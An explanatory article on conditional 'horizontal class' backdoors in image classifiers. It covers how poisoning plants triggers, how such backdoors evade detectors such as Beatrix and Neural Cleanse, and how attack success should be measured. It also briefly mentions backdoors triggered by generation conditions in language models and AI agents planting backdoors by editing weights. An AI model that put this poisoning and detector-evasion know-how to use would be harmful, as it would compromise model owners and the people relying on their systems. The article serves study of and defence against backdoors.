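# Conditional backdoor attacks bound to a natural feature shared across classes

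## Backdoors in image classifiers and how they get in

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. The attacker sets off the behaviour by adding a trigger to the input, such as a pattern of pixels or a real object like a sticker or a pair of sunglasses. The target class is the wrong answer the attacker wants from the model. Much of the research on backdoors concerns systems that recognise images. Conditional backdoors are backdoors in such systems whose trigger works only when the picture also contains some ordinary feature, such as a smile or falling rain. Like the older, simpler kind, they have a trigger and a target class.

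### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A program that reads handwritten digits has ten classes, 0 to 9. In a face recognition system at an office door, each enrolled person is a class. The classifier receives the picture as a list of pixel brightness values, uses them to compute a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. The computation depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large neural network has millions of them.

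Nobody sets these weights by hand. The developer collects pictures that already carry the right answer, called a label, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's answers come close to the labels. In symbols, training looks for

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $S$ training pictures, $z_i$ is its label, $F_\Theta(x_i)$ is the model's output with weights $\Theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output lies from the label.

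Training rewards a classifier for predicting the right labels, whatever features it uses to do so. It therefore tends to exploit any regularity in the pictures that predicts the labels, even one that a person would dismiss as irrelevant. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. A backdoor is also a shortcut, but one that someone planted deliberately.

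Before deploying a model, its owner normally tests it on a validation set of labelled images not used in training, and usually accepts it if the score is high. But the validation set contains ordinary images, so the score measures only how the model behaves on such images.

### The basic attack

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attack that exploits that gap. The attacker picks a trigger and a target class, stamps the trigger on copies of a random share of the training pictures, labels the copies with the target class, and adds them to the training set. Training then runs much as usual.

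The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. The researchers had checked that this corner is always dark in the original images. In one series, they relabelled patched images of one digit as another, covering all 90 possible pairs. The backdoored networks failed to give patched test images the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. Their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and for some pairs it was lower. An owner checking only validation accuracy would have had no reason to reject any of these models.

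A backdoored network can be pictured as two networks, one that classifies the digit and one that detects the trigger and overrides the first when the trigger is present. The owner chooses the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network, and a single set of weights has to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues found traces of this division. Some filters in the first layer of their digit network responded specifically to the trigger. In a later network for traffic signs, groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger appeared in the image.

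The attack does not need a deep network, either. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, repeated it with three much simpler kinds of model, using 8,000 training images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, which shows items of clothing in the same format. They put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of some images, covering nine of each image's 784 pixels, and relabelled those images as class 0. Their lowest poisoning rate was 5%, or about 400 images per dataset.

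This was enough to make logistic regression assign 98.6% of patched MNIST test images to class 0. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.1%, against 90.05% before the attack. Logistic regression does little more than multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results, so it can implement the backdoor with large class 0 weights on the nine corner pixels. Across all 18 combinations of dataset, model and poisoning rate, the attack succeeded on between 96.7% and 100% of patched images, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points.

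Khan and Abusaqer also tried giving random wrong labels to unpatched images. At a rate of 20%, this lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by seven percentage points, whereas patching and relabelling 20% of images lowered it by a quarter of a point. This may be because random wrong labels conflict with the correct ones, so fitting one set makes the model fit the other less well. With the patch, the model can fit both sets by treating images with the square as a separate case.

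Gu and colleagues moved from digits, a toy problem, to a detector for US traffic signs that sorted them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were pictures of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The three backdoored models classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the model without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored models. With the bomb as trigger, though, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, which an owner who checked each class separately might well have noticed.

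The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. In that one photograph, the model classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work with sunglasses, T-shirts and stickers, and reports that physical triggers work well under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

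A backdoor attacker therefore has to act twice, once during training and again when the model is in use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning and lists backdoors as the only kind that requires control over both the training data and the later inputs. An adversarial example, the better-known way to fool a classifier, needs only the later step, in which the attacker searches for a small change to the input that confuses a model trained without tampering. A backdoor attacker can choose the trigger in advance and can pick something that looks ordinary.

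### Two ways in

How much the attacker can do depends on which part of the work the victim outsources. The main study of conditional backdoors, *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), considers two cases, and most of the literature uses one or the other.

In the first scenario, called data outsourcing, the victim trains the model but gets the pictures from paid crowd workers, volunteers, or the open web. The attacker supplies some of the pictures, but does not know the model's architecture, cannot control the training, and prefers to poison no more than a few per cent of the data. The victim holds the whole training set, including the poisoned pictures, and can search it.

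Reese and colleagues describe one practical way for an attacker to tamper with training images. Large image collections are sometimes spread over many web domains, and anyone who buys an expired domain can change the files that developers still download from it. The basic attack requires control over both the images and their labels, but the buyer may control only the images. An attacker who cannot change the labels has to use a different technique, which NIST calls clean-label poisoning.

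In the second case, model outsourcing, the victim lacks the computing power or skill to train a model and pays a third party to do it. If that party is the attacker, they face almost no restrictions. They see all the training data and the architecture, can poison as much data as they like, can change the training loss, and could even set weights by hand. The victim receives only the finished model and never sees the poisoned images, so they can only test the model. Gu and colleagues assume the victim accepts it if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed threshold.

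*BadNets* describes an attack on outsourced training, in which the attacker trains the model and uses poisoned data to insert the backdoor, though people often cite it as the original data-poisoning attack. For some of the digit attacks, the researchers had to change the step size or batch size before training would converge, which someone who only contributes images could not do.

A victim who downloads a ready-made model is in much the same position. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The backdoor survived, but in a much weaker form. They had trained it to cause random wrong answers rather than a fixed target class, and the original US network classified only 1.3% of signs with the trigger correctly. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly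 more than an equivalent network without the backdoor, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

Both routes are still current. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes two realistic scenarios, a poisoned dataset on a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face and a training contractor who is the attacker. A newer technique requires no training. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook had AI agents plant backdoors in models that process both images and text, by editing a tiny fraction of the weights, for under $30 each. As with outsourced training, the victim receives a finished file.

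### How real the threat is

Backdoor attacks are clearly possible, but there is little evidence of their actual use. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being found in the wild, and that most public cases are academic proofs of concept or fairly simple attempts. They ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They did find related abuse, such as repository models that carry ordinary malicious code and attempts to change what Gmail's spam filter classifies as spam. I would put only moderate weight on the failure to find backdoors, since they acknowledge that detectors can always miss one, and a dormant backdoor causes no problems for the model's owner to report.

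The published attack results also come from convenient conditions. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, another collection of tiny images, while only about a fifth of the papers used the harder ImageNet. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in updates, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) compares the usual idealised set-up with a practical one. Backdoors remained a threat in the practical set-up, but they worked less reliably and harmed ordinary performance more than the literature suggests.

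The supply chain that these attacks depend on is growing. Reese and colleagues point out that trained models keep replacing hand-written rules, which gives attackers more to gain. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Many groups have demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers, but nobody has yet caught a criminal or a state using one.

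### Source-agnostic and source-specific backdoors

Backdoors also differ in whose pictures they affect. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a face recognition model, using a pair of sunglasses as the trigger and "administrator" as the target class. With a source-agnostic backdoor, the model classifies anyone wearing the sunglasses as the administrator. A source-specific backdoor works only for certain people, the source classes, and the model still recognises everyone else correctly when they wear the same sunglasses.

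Let $T(x)$ be picture $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ the true class of $x$, and $y_t$ the target class. A source-agnostic backdoor makes the classifier $f$ give $f(T(x)) = y_t$ for every $x$. A source-specific backdoor gives $f(T(x)) = y_t$ when $y$ is one of the chosen source classes and $f(T(x)) = y$ otherwise.

A source-specific backdoor takes more work to plant. If the attacker only patches and relabels pictures from the source classes, the model has no examples from which to learn to ignore the patch on other classes. The TrojAI team, which built 19,264 models for its tests, about half of them with backdoors, therefore also put the trigger on pictures from other classes and left their labels correct. The patch alone then no longer predicted the label, so the model had to learn the combination of patch and source class.

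The extra work makes the backdoor harder to notice. A source-agnostic backdoor activates whenever any employee happens to wear the trigger sunglasses, and most defences are designed to find that kind.

In the "all-to-all" attack from *BadNets*, the trigger's effect depended on the rest of the image. The same patch made the network classify each digit as the next one, so a patched 3 became a 4 and a patched 4 became a 5. To produce these labels, the network had to combine the digit's identity with the presence of the patch. Its error on patched images, measured against the attacker's intended labels, averaged only 0.56%.

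In all these attacks, the trigger's effect depends only on the image's class. If the sunglasses make the classifier label one photograph of an employee as the administrator, they should do the same for every other photograph of that employee, whatever the weather or the employee's expression.

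## What it means to bind a backdoor to a shared feature

The horizontal class backdoor (HCB) works on some photographs of an employee and not on others. Ma and colleagues first described it in 2023 and presented it in October 2024 at CCS, a leading conference on computer security. Their running example again uses sunglasses as the trigger and "administrator" as the target class. The model classifies anyone who smiles while wearing the sunglasses as the administrator, but it still correctly identifies an employee who wears them with a straight face.

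Ma and colleagues call the smile an innocuous feature, meaning a natural attribute that is irrelevant to the model's task and appears in some samples of many classes. A face recognition system should name a person correctly whatever their expression. Other examples are rain or snow for a self-driving car, and paper colour for a program that reads handwritten digits. A picture with the chosen feature is an effective sample, and one without it is a non-effective sample.

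The word "horizontal" in "horizontal class backdoor" (HCB) comes from picturing the data as a grid of photographs, with one column for each person and the smiling photographs in the bottom rows. A source-agnostic backdoor affects the whole grid, and a source-specific one affects a few whole columns. Ma and colleagues call both vertical class backdoors (VCBs). An HCB affects the bottom rows, which run across all the columns.

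### The two definitions

Let $\mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_k$ be the sets of pictures belonging to the affected classes, and let $f_{bd}$ be the backdoored model. As before, $T(x)$ is picture $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ is its true class and $y_t$ is the target class. A model has a VCB if

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{D}_1 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{D}_k: \quad f_{bd}(x) = y \;\wedge\; f_{bd}(T(x)) = y_t .$$

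The model classifies every picture from an affected class correctly unless the picture contains the trigger, in which case the model puts it in the target class.

For the HCB, Ma and colleagues divide the whole dataset by the innocuous feature instead of by class. Let $\mathcal{D}^e$ be the set of effective samples and $\mathcal{D}^{ne}$ the set of non-effective samples. A model has an HCB if

$$\begin{cases} \forall x \in \mathcal{D}^{e}: & f_{bd}(x) = y \;\wedge\; f_{bd}(T(x)) = y_t \\ \forall x \in \mathcal{D}^{ne}: & f_{bd}(x) = y \;\wedge\; f_{bd}(T(x)) = y . \end{cases}$$

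The first line covers smiling faces, which the model classifies correctly until the trigger appears. The second line covers all other faces, which it classifies correctly with or without the trigger. For an employee called Maria, this gives four possible photographs and one wrong answer:

| | Maria is not smiling | Maria is smiling |
|---|---|---|
| **No sunglasses** | Maria | Maria |
| **Trigger sunglasses** | Maria | Administrator |

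Replacing Maria with any other employee changes the name in three cells and leaves the fourth unchanged. The backdoor is a logical "and" of the sunglasses and the smile, so neither has any effect alone.

These definitions describe a perfect backdoor, and trained models only come close. The sunglasses are an illustration, and in most of their experiments Ma and colleagues used a small white square as the trigger. When they could supply poisoned data but not control training, the square worked on 92.6% of smiling faces.

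The older backdoors and the HCB fit a common form. In each case the model classifies clean pictures correctly, and its answer to a picture with the trigger depends on some condition $c(x)$:

$$f_{bd}(T(x)) = \begin{cases} y_t & \text{if } c(x) \text{ holds} \\ y & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The condition always holds for a source-agnostic backdoor. A source-specific backdoor requires $x$ to belong to one of the chosen classes, and an HCB requires $x$ to show the feature.

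An attacker can also combine conditions. Using GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, Ma and colleagues built a backdoor that required the trigger, rain and a particular class of sign together. The attack still succeeded more than 85% of the time when they limited it to a few source classes, and it seldom affected rainy pictures of other signs.

Earlier surveys had no category for this kind of condition. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) divides backdoors only into source-agnostic and source-specific kinds. Some recent definitions are even narrower. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* defines a backdoor by a trigger that sends most clean inputs to the target class. An HCB tied to an uncommon feature would not qualify, because its trigger would fail on most pictures.

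An attacker can plant an HCB with a small change to the training method for source-specific backdoors. The pictures that have the trigger but keep their correct labels are those that lack the feature, instead of those from other classes.

### Attacks that look similar

The backdoor most similar to the HCB is the composite backdoor, whose trigger combines features of two classes. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a face recognition model that identified persons A and B correctly in separate photographs but output "person C" when both appeared in one picture. They also made an object detector report a traffic light wherever a person held an umbrella overhead, and a news classifier label a text "business" when it combined sport and world news.

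Like an HCB, a composite backdoor needs two things at once, each harmless alone. In an HCB, one of them is a feature like a smile, which does not identify a person. In a composite backdoor, both are features the face recognition model already responds to, such as person A's face, which it has to recognise. The composite attack therefore needs no foreign object such as a sticker.

The attacker can also add the faces of A and B to a photograph of somebody else. When Lin and colleagues put them in the background of such photographs, the model classified 81.7% of the photographs as person C. Adding the two faces to any picture of any person can therefore activate the backdoor, so Ma and colleagues count the composite backdoor as vertical.

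Lin and colleagues made many of their poisoned pictures by joining parts of two images, which left a visible seam. They also joined pairs of images from the same class and kept the correct label, so that the model would not learn to use the seam alone as a shortcut.

In a test on CIFAR-10, a backdoor meant to make the model classify a combination of an aeroplane and a car as a bird worked 80.8% of the time. Training without the correctly labelled joined images raised the rate to 98.4%, but the model then reacted mainly to the seam, and a backdoor scanner easily detected the backdoor. The correctly labelled trigger pictures in HCB training similarly stop the model from relying on the trigger alone.

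In other attacks, often called semantic backdoors, a natural feature is the whole trigger. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) trained a model to classify anyone who smiled as the target person. They had in mind automated passport gates, where travellers may have to take off their glasses but aren't asked to stop smiling. At the highest poisoning rate, the attack worked on 90% of smiling test faces, but there were only ten such faces.

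In the table above, a backdoor of this kind would put the target class in both cells of the "smiling" column. It would be hard to hide wherever people smile at cameras. Sarkar and colleagues describe an attacker who trains the model on expressionless faces for its normal task. An owner who tested that model on ordinary snapshots would probably see many smiling people classified as the same person. With an HCB, a smile doesn't change the model's prediction unless the trigger is also present.

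In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) chose a feature that few people have. They used editing software to add a tall purple hairstyle only to photographs of the target person, so every label stayed correct. In tests with 20 identities, the trained model classified other people with purple hair as the target person 78% to 81% of the time.

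Zhu and colleagues warn that this attack can fail if the attribute is common. Every correctly labelled picture of somebody else with purple hair trains the model not to identify the target by purple hair. An HCB can use a common feature, such as a smile, because the backdoored model is supposed to label smiling faces correctly when the trigger is absent. Correctly labelled pictures of such faces help train it not to misclassify a face because of a smile alone.

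Researchers also use the term "conditional backdoor" for attacks that don't depend on natural features. In *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, Duan, Hua and colleagues (2024) describe what they call the first conditional backdoor attack. Their model misbehaves when an image has gone through JPEG compression, whatever the image shows, and the attacker adds no separate trigger.

In language models, the condition can be a requirement the user sets for the output. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*, planted backdoors triggered by such generation conditions instead of by unusual words in the prompt. The model behaves harmfully under the condition the attacker chose and normally under others. The attack succeeded 94.3% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo.

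A third attack does combine a visible trigger with a condition, but the condition is how many images the system is processing at once. In *Capacity Overflow*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked mixture-of-experts models, which divide an image into pieces and send each piece to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Each expert can process only a limited number of pieces at a time. The attackers planted an ordinary backdoor in an early layer and trained a deeper layer to cancel its effect. When the system processes many images together, the deeper layer's experts fill up, the surplus pieces skip them, and the backdoor takes effect.

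This trigger worked on 76% to 87% of images in large batches and on fewer than 9% in small ones. An auditor who tests a few pictures at a time can therefore see correct answers for pictures that the deployed system gets wrong. An HCB does not depend on batch size, so a picture that activates it once will activate it again.

### Features that strain the definition

The definition of an HCB divides pictures by whether they show the feature, but it does not specify how the feature is spread over the classes. Suppose $p_k$ is the share of pictures in class $k$ that show it. If $p_k = 1$ for every class, the definition describes a source-agnostic backdoor. If $p_k$ is 1 for some classes and 0 for the rest, it describes a source-specific one. Only values in between make the backdoor horizontal. The formula therefore covers all three types, and the accompanying description excludes the two older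 ones by describing an innocuous feature as something irrelevant to the task that only part of a class shows.

Real datasets don't fit this description exactly. Ma and colleagues tested the attack on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using 5,261 training pictures of 200 people, about 26 each. Some of these people never wear glasses or never open their mouths in the pictures. The attack still worked with both features, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the feature does not have to appear in every class.

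In a single model, a backdoor bound to glasses can be vertical for one person and horizontal for another. If a celebrity wears glasses in every photograph, the trigger works on all of that person's pictures, so the backdoor is vertical for that class. It is horizontal for someone who wears glasses in only some photographs, and inactive for someone who never wears them.

Suppose the third person puts on glasses for the first time, together with the trigger. By the definition, the new photograph is an effective sample and should activate the backdoor. But the model was never trained on photographs of this person in glasses, so it would have to generalize from other faces. An attacker who does not normally wear glasses would want to know whether it does. An average success rate over everyone does not measure this, because people with no effective samples contribute nothing to it.

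Glasses also correlate with identity because some people nearly always wear them. A face recognition model can therefore use glasses as a clue to who someone is, even if it ideally should not. This probably helps the attacker, since detecting glasses is already useful for the model's normal task, without any poisoning. The correlation also means the backdoor affects some people much more than others, which makes it more like a source-specific backdoor.

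Ma and colleagues applied the idea of irrelevance even more loosely in a test on skin lesions. The model sorted close-up images into nine diagnostic categories, and the innocuous feature was that the patient was under 55. Age is relevant to diagnosis because many skin cancers become more common as people get older. The attack still worked, but it needed extra training on age to work well.

The "and" in the table also works with a feature that is relevant to the class, but an irrelevant one helps the attacker because it is likely to occur in many classes and nobody is likely to check for it. As the feature becomes more informative about the class, an HCB gradually turns into a related type of backdoor. If the feature is membership of a chosen class, the backdoor is source-specific. If it is a recognisable part of another class, such as the wheels of a car, the attack is close to a composite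 backdoor.

### Is it a new type of backdoor?

Ma and colleagues claim that all earlier backdoors are vertical and that the HCB is a new type of backdoor, not just a new attack. To support this, they distinguish the trigger type from the backdoor type. The trigger type is what the attacker does to the picture, represented by the function $T$. The backdoor type is how the model responds, in particular which pictures the trigger works on. In their view, composite attacks introduced a new trigger but left the backdoor vertical, whereas the HCB changes the backdoor and can use any trigger.

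There is some evidence that the "and" between trigger and feature does not depend on one particular trigger. Ma and colleagues replaced the white square with two different triggers, a slight warping of the whole image and a faint reflection laid over it. On traffic signs with rain as the feature, the results were broadly similar, though the white square worked best.

Whether all earlier backdoors are vertical depends on what counts as the same trigger. In dynamic backdoors, a generator computes a different pattern for each picture. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes two such attacks in which a pattern made for one picture does not work on any other. If "the trigger" means a particular pattern, these backdoors are not vertical, because the pattern fails on other pictures from the same class.

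They become vertical if the trigger is instead taken to be the whole procedure that computes a suitable pattern for each picture and adds it. Ma and colleagues reasonably treat them this way. But a trigger function that is allowed to depend on the picture and change it freely can also add a smile or rain.

This leads to the main objection, which is that the trigger and the feature together are just a compound trigger. The objection can be made precise. Let $R(x)$ be picture $x$ with rain added, and let $T^*(x) = T(R(x))$, so that $T^*$ adds the rain and then the white square. Every picture $R(x)$ has the feature. A perfect HCB tied to rain therefore gives

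$$f_{bd}(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f_{bd}(T^*(x)) = y_t \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in every class.}$$

This is the definition of a source-agnostic VCB. The same model, with the same weights, has an HCB if the trigger is $T$ and a VCB if the trigger is $T^*$.

An attacker could also run $T^*$ in practice. Ma and colleagues added rain to photographs of traffic signs with an image-editing library instead of collecting photographs taken in the rain, and an attacker could use the same software. They write that attackers could create other features digitally too. When they explain why one defence fails, they describe the innocuous feature as "a partial component of the trigger", which is the same point as the objection.

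*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* treats a backdoor as a region in the model's internal representation of pictures, and any change that moves pictures into this region as a possible trigger. On this view, the white square and the combination of rain and square are two triggers for one backdoor. The square alone moves only rainy pictures into the region, while the combination moves all pictures there.

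One can still defend the distinction between trigger and condition by what the attacker controls. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues attacked an object detector, a model that finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them. The detector missed a person in a particular blue T-shirt when it was raining. The attacker can put on the T-shirt but has to wait for the rain, so it makes sense to call the T-shirt the trigger and the rain a condition. At an office door, however, the attacker can both put on the sunglasses and smile, so the two work as a compound trigger in practice. Whether the feature is part of the trigger therefore depends on the situation in which someone uses the model, even though the model itself may be the same.

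The HCB is therefore better described as a new way to divide up a trigger than as a new type of backdoor. The division still matters to a defender because half of the trigger is already present in ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, where it looks like normal variation. A defender who searches for a small pattern that works on most pictures will not find one, because the white square alone does not work on most pictures, and the square combined with the natural feature is not a small pattern.

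*Isolate Trigger* (2025), a paper on detecting and removing backdoors, lists the HCB as a separate attack. Its description follows the abstract by Ma and colleagues almost word for word, so it is better evidence that others have adopted the term than that they have examined the argument for it.

### The comparison with composite backdoors

Ma and colleagues also support their claim with an experiment using Beatrix, the detector from the 2022 paper, which learns what a model's internal activity normally looks like for each class and flags inputs that depart from it. They reason that if the composite backdoor is vertical and the HCB is not, a good defence against vertical backdoors should catch only the composite backdoor. Minhui Xue co-wrote both papers, so the failure to detect the HCB was probably not due to unfamiliarity with the tool.

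In a test on MNIST digits, a composite backdoor made the model classify a picture combining half a 0 and half a 1 as a 2. Beatrix identified 2 as the infected class. When it screened individual pictures, it caught 87.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones.

For the HCB, the trigger was a white square and the feature was black paper. Beatrix failed to identify the infected class in every run when the attacker had only poisoned the data. When the attacker had controlled the training and Beatrix screened individual pictures, it missed 87.3% of those that activated the backdoor. The paper also reports 87.3% as a share caught, which may be a coincidence or a slip.

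The result shows that Beatrix handled these two attacks very differently, but it is much weaker evidence that the type of backdoor explains the difference, because the attacks differed in other ways too. The composite model classified only 86.1% of clean digits correctly, against 99.1% for the HCB model. Lin and colleagues' composite attacks reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points in any of their seven tasks. The composite backdoor in the comparison was therefore unusually poor, and an owner who tested the model on ordinary digits would probably have rejected it without using a detector.

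The poisoned pictures also differed in how strange they looked. Half a 0 joined to half a 1 is unlike any normal digit, whereas a small white square leaves most of the picture unchanged. A detector of unusual activity might therefore catch the joined digits more easily, whatever type of backdoor the model had.

Another possible problem is that the white square could be invisible on white paper. If so, the model did not have to learn the combination of square and paper colour. It could have learned to react to any visible white square, like a basic backdoor, and the square would still have failed on white paper. Beatrix's failure would then need another explanation. One possibility is that each digit class contained pictures on both black and white paper, which made the range of normal activity so wide that the activity caused by the square did not stand out.

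This cannot be the full explanation, because Beatrix also missed most HCB attacks on traffic signs, where a white square should be visible in both dry and rainy pictures. But Ma and colleagues report no composite attack on traffic signs for comparison.

Even a flawless version of the experiment would not settle whether the HCB is a new type of backdoor, because composite backdoors also once evaded detectors. Lin and colleagues tested theirs against two leading scanners of the time. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small pattern that sends most pictures to one class, and it flags a model whose anomaly score exceeds 2. The composite models scored 1.26 on everyday objects and 1.60 on traffic signs, close to the 1.37 and 1.57 of clean models. The other scanner, ABS, looks for individual neurons that can force the model's answer and tries to reconstruct a trigger from them. Its best attempt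 changed the composite model's answer for 22% of pictures and a clean model's answer for 24%.

A year later, *EX-RAY* (2021) reported that an improved version of ABS could detect composite backdoors. The type of attack had not changed, but the scanner could now reconstruct much larger triggers, up to 600 pixels, and had an added step to remove false alarms. One reconstructed trigger contained parts of a car, including wheels. The test covered 20 clean models and 5 with composite backdoors.

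A more informative test of the HCB would keep the dataset, the model and the white square the same and change only whether the backdoor needs the feature. If Beatrix detected the backdoor that doesn't need the feature but missed the one that does, the feature would be the likely reason. Ma and colleagues say that existing defences detect a white square most easily when it belongs to a vertical backdoor, but they do not include that case in their comparison with the composite attack.

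## How attack success is measured across classes

Researchers usually describe a backdoor by the model's accuracy on clean pictures and the attack success rate. Abad and colleagues define the attack success rate as the fraction of inputs with the trigger that activate the backdoor. Of the defences they reviewed, about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences were published with an attack success rate, while only 48% and 39% were published with clean accuracy.

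For a horizontal class backdoor, a success rate defined this way could take almost any value, depending on how many of the test pictures show the innocuous feature. Abad and colleagues do not address this problem. They distinguish only source-agnostic and source-specific attacks, and none of the five attacks in their experiments depends on a natural feature. Ma and colleagues use four rates because of this problem.

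### The four rates

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the test set. Let $E$ be the effective samples in it whose true class is not the target class, and $N$ the non-effective samples whose true class is not the target class. Vertical bars stand for the number of pictures in a set. The four rates are

$$\text{clean data accuracy} = \frac{|\{x \in \mathcal{D} : f_{bd}(x) = y\}|}{|\mathcal{D}|}$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in E : f_{bd}(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|E|}$$

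$$\text{feature-only false activation rate} = \frac{|\{x \in E : f_{bd}(x) = y_t\}|}{|E|}$$

$$\text{trigger-only false activation rate} = \frac{|\{x \in N : f_{bd}(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|N|}$$

In the office example, the attack success rate covers smiling employees who wear the trigger sunglasses. The feature-only rate covers smiling employees without the sunglasses, and the trigger-only rate covers unsmiling employees who wear them. An attacker wants the first two rates in the list to be high and the two false activation rates, feature-only and trigger-only, to be low.

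Ma and colleagues call the false activation rates "false positive rates". Papers on defences normally use that term for a different quantity, how often a detector raises a false alarm.

The success rate alone cannot identify a conditional backdoor, because quite different models can share it. Three perfect backdoors illustrate this:

| Backdoor | Attack success | Feature-only | Trigger-only |
|---|---|---|---|
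| Sunglasses alone activate it | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A smile alone activates it | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both are necessary | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy on clean data does not always reveal the backdoor in the middle row. If only one picture in a hundred shows the feature, a model that assigns every such picture to the target class loses about one percentage point of accuracy.

Real attacks don't always follow their intended condition. *T-Backdoor* (2026) describes an attack meant to work only on three source classes. It succeeded on 79% to 84% of samples from those classes, depending on the trigger, but the trigger also worked on 27% to 41% of samples from other classes. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports a similar false trigger rate for object detectors that misbehave when two objects, such as a person and an umbrella, interact in a particular way.

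Testing without the trigger matters just as much, because a high success rate can look like a strong backdoor even when the trigger has no effect. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a model that identifies vehicles by their sound classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the attacker's patch. The attacker had relabelled about a quarter of the roughly 182 truck recordings in the training set, and the model had failed to learn what a truck sounds like.

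The four rates don't cover every error that the definition of an HCB rules out. The trigger-only rate counts only samples classified as the target class, so if sunglasses make the model mistake an unsmiling Maria for another ordinary employee, the error isn't counted in any of the four rates. To detect it, a tester would also have to measure ordinary accuracy on non-effective samples with the trigger.

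### A worked example

In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 pictures, 100 in each of ten classes, and 300 of the pictures show the feature. The target class contains 30 of those 300. The other nine classes therefore have 270 pictures with the feature, which are the effective samples, and 630 without it, which are the non-effective samples.

| Rate | Pictures tested | Pictures counted | Result |
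|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data accuracy | 1,000 without the trigger | 970 correct | 97.0% |
| Attack success | 270 with feature and trigger | 250 in the target class | 92.6% |
| Feature-only false activation | 270 with the feature alone | 3 in the target class | 1.1% |
| Trigger-only false activation | 630 with the trigger alone | 14 in the target class | 2.2% |

The 100 pictures from the target class count only towards clean data accuracy. They would distort the other rates, because assigning them to the target class is correct and is not evidence of the backdoor. Suppose the model classifies all 100 correctly, with or without the trigger. Including them would raise the attack success rate only slightly, from 92.6% to 93.3% (280 out of 300). But it would raise the trigger-only rate from 2.2% to 12.0% (84 out of 700) and the feature-only rate from 1.1% to 11.0% (33 out of 300).

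In general, if a share $q$ of the tested pictures belongs to the target class and the model classifies them all correctly, a true rate $r$ becomes

$$(1-q)\,r + q = r + q\,(1-r).$$

The error is $q(1-r)$, which is close to zero when $r$ is close to 100% and close to $q$ when $r$ is close to zero.

Papers differ on whether they count the target class when measuring attack success. Khan and Abusaqer leave it out, as do Riaz and Yu (2026) in *Low-ASR Backdoors*. In an earlier paper on triggers (2023), Abad and colleagues average over a test set in which every picture has the trigger and mention no exclusion. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, deliberately keep the target class and argue that including it makes little difference, especially when success is close to 100%. That is true of the success rate, but a conditional backdoor also has two rates that should be close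 to zero, and for those the difference can be larger than the rate itself.

Ma and colleagues define the false activation rates as shares of samples "misclassified" into the target class. A sample already in that class cannot be misclassified into it, so the definition seems to exclude target-class samples, though the paper does not say so explicitly. Their results on handwritten digits fit this reading. The ten classes are similar in size, so counting the target digit would have pushed both false activation rates to about 10%, but they report 0.8% and 0.3% for the attacker who only supplies data.

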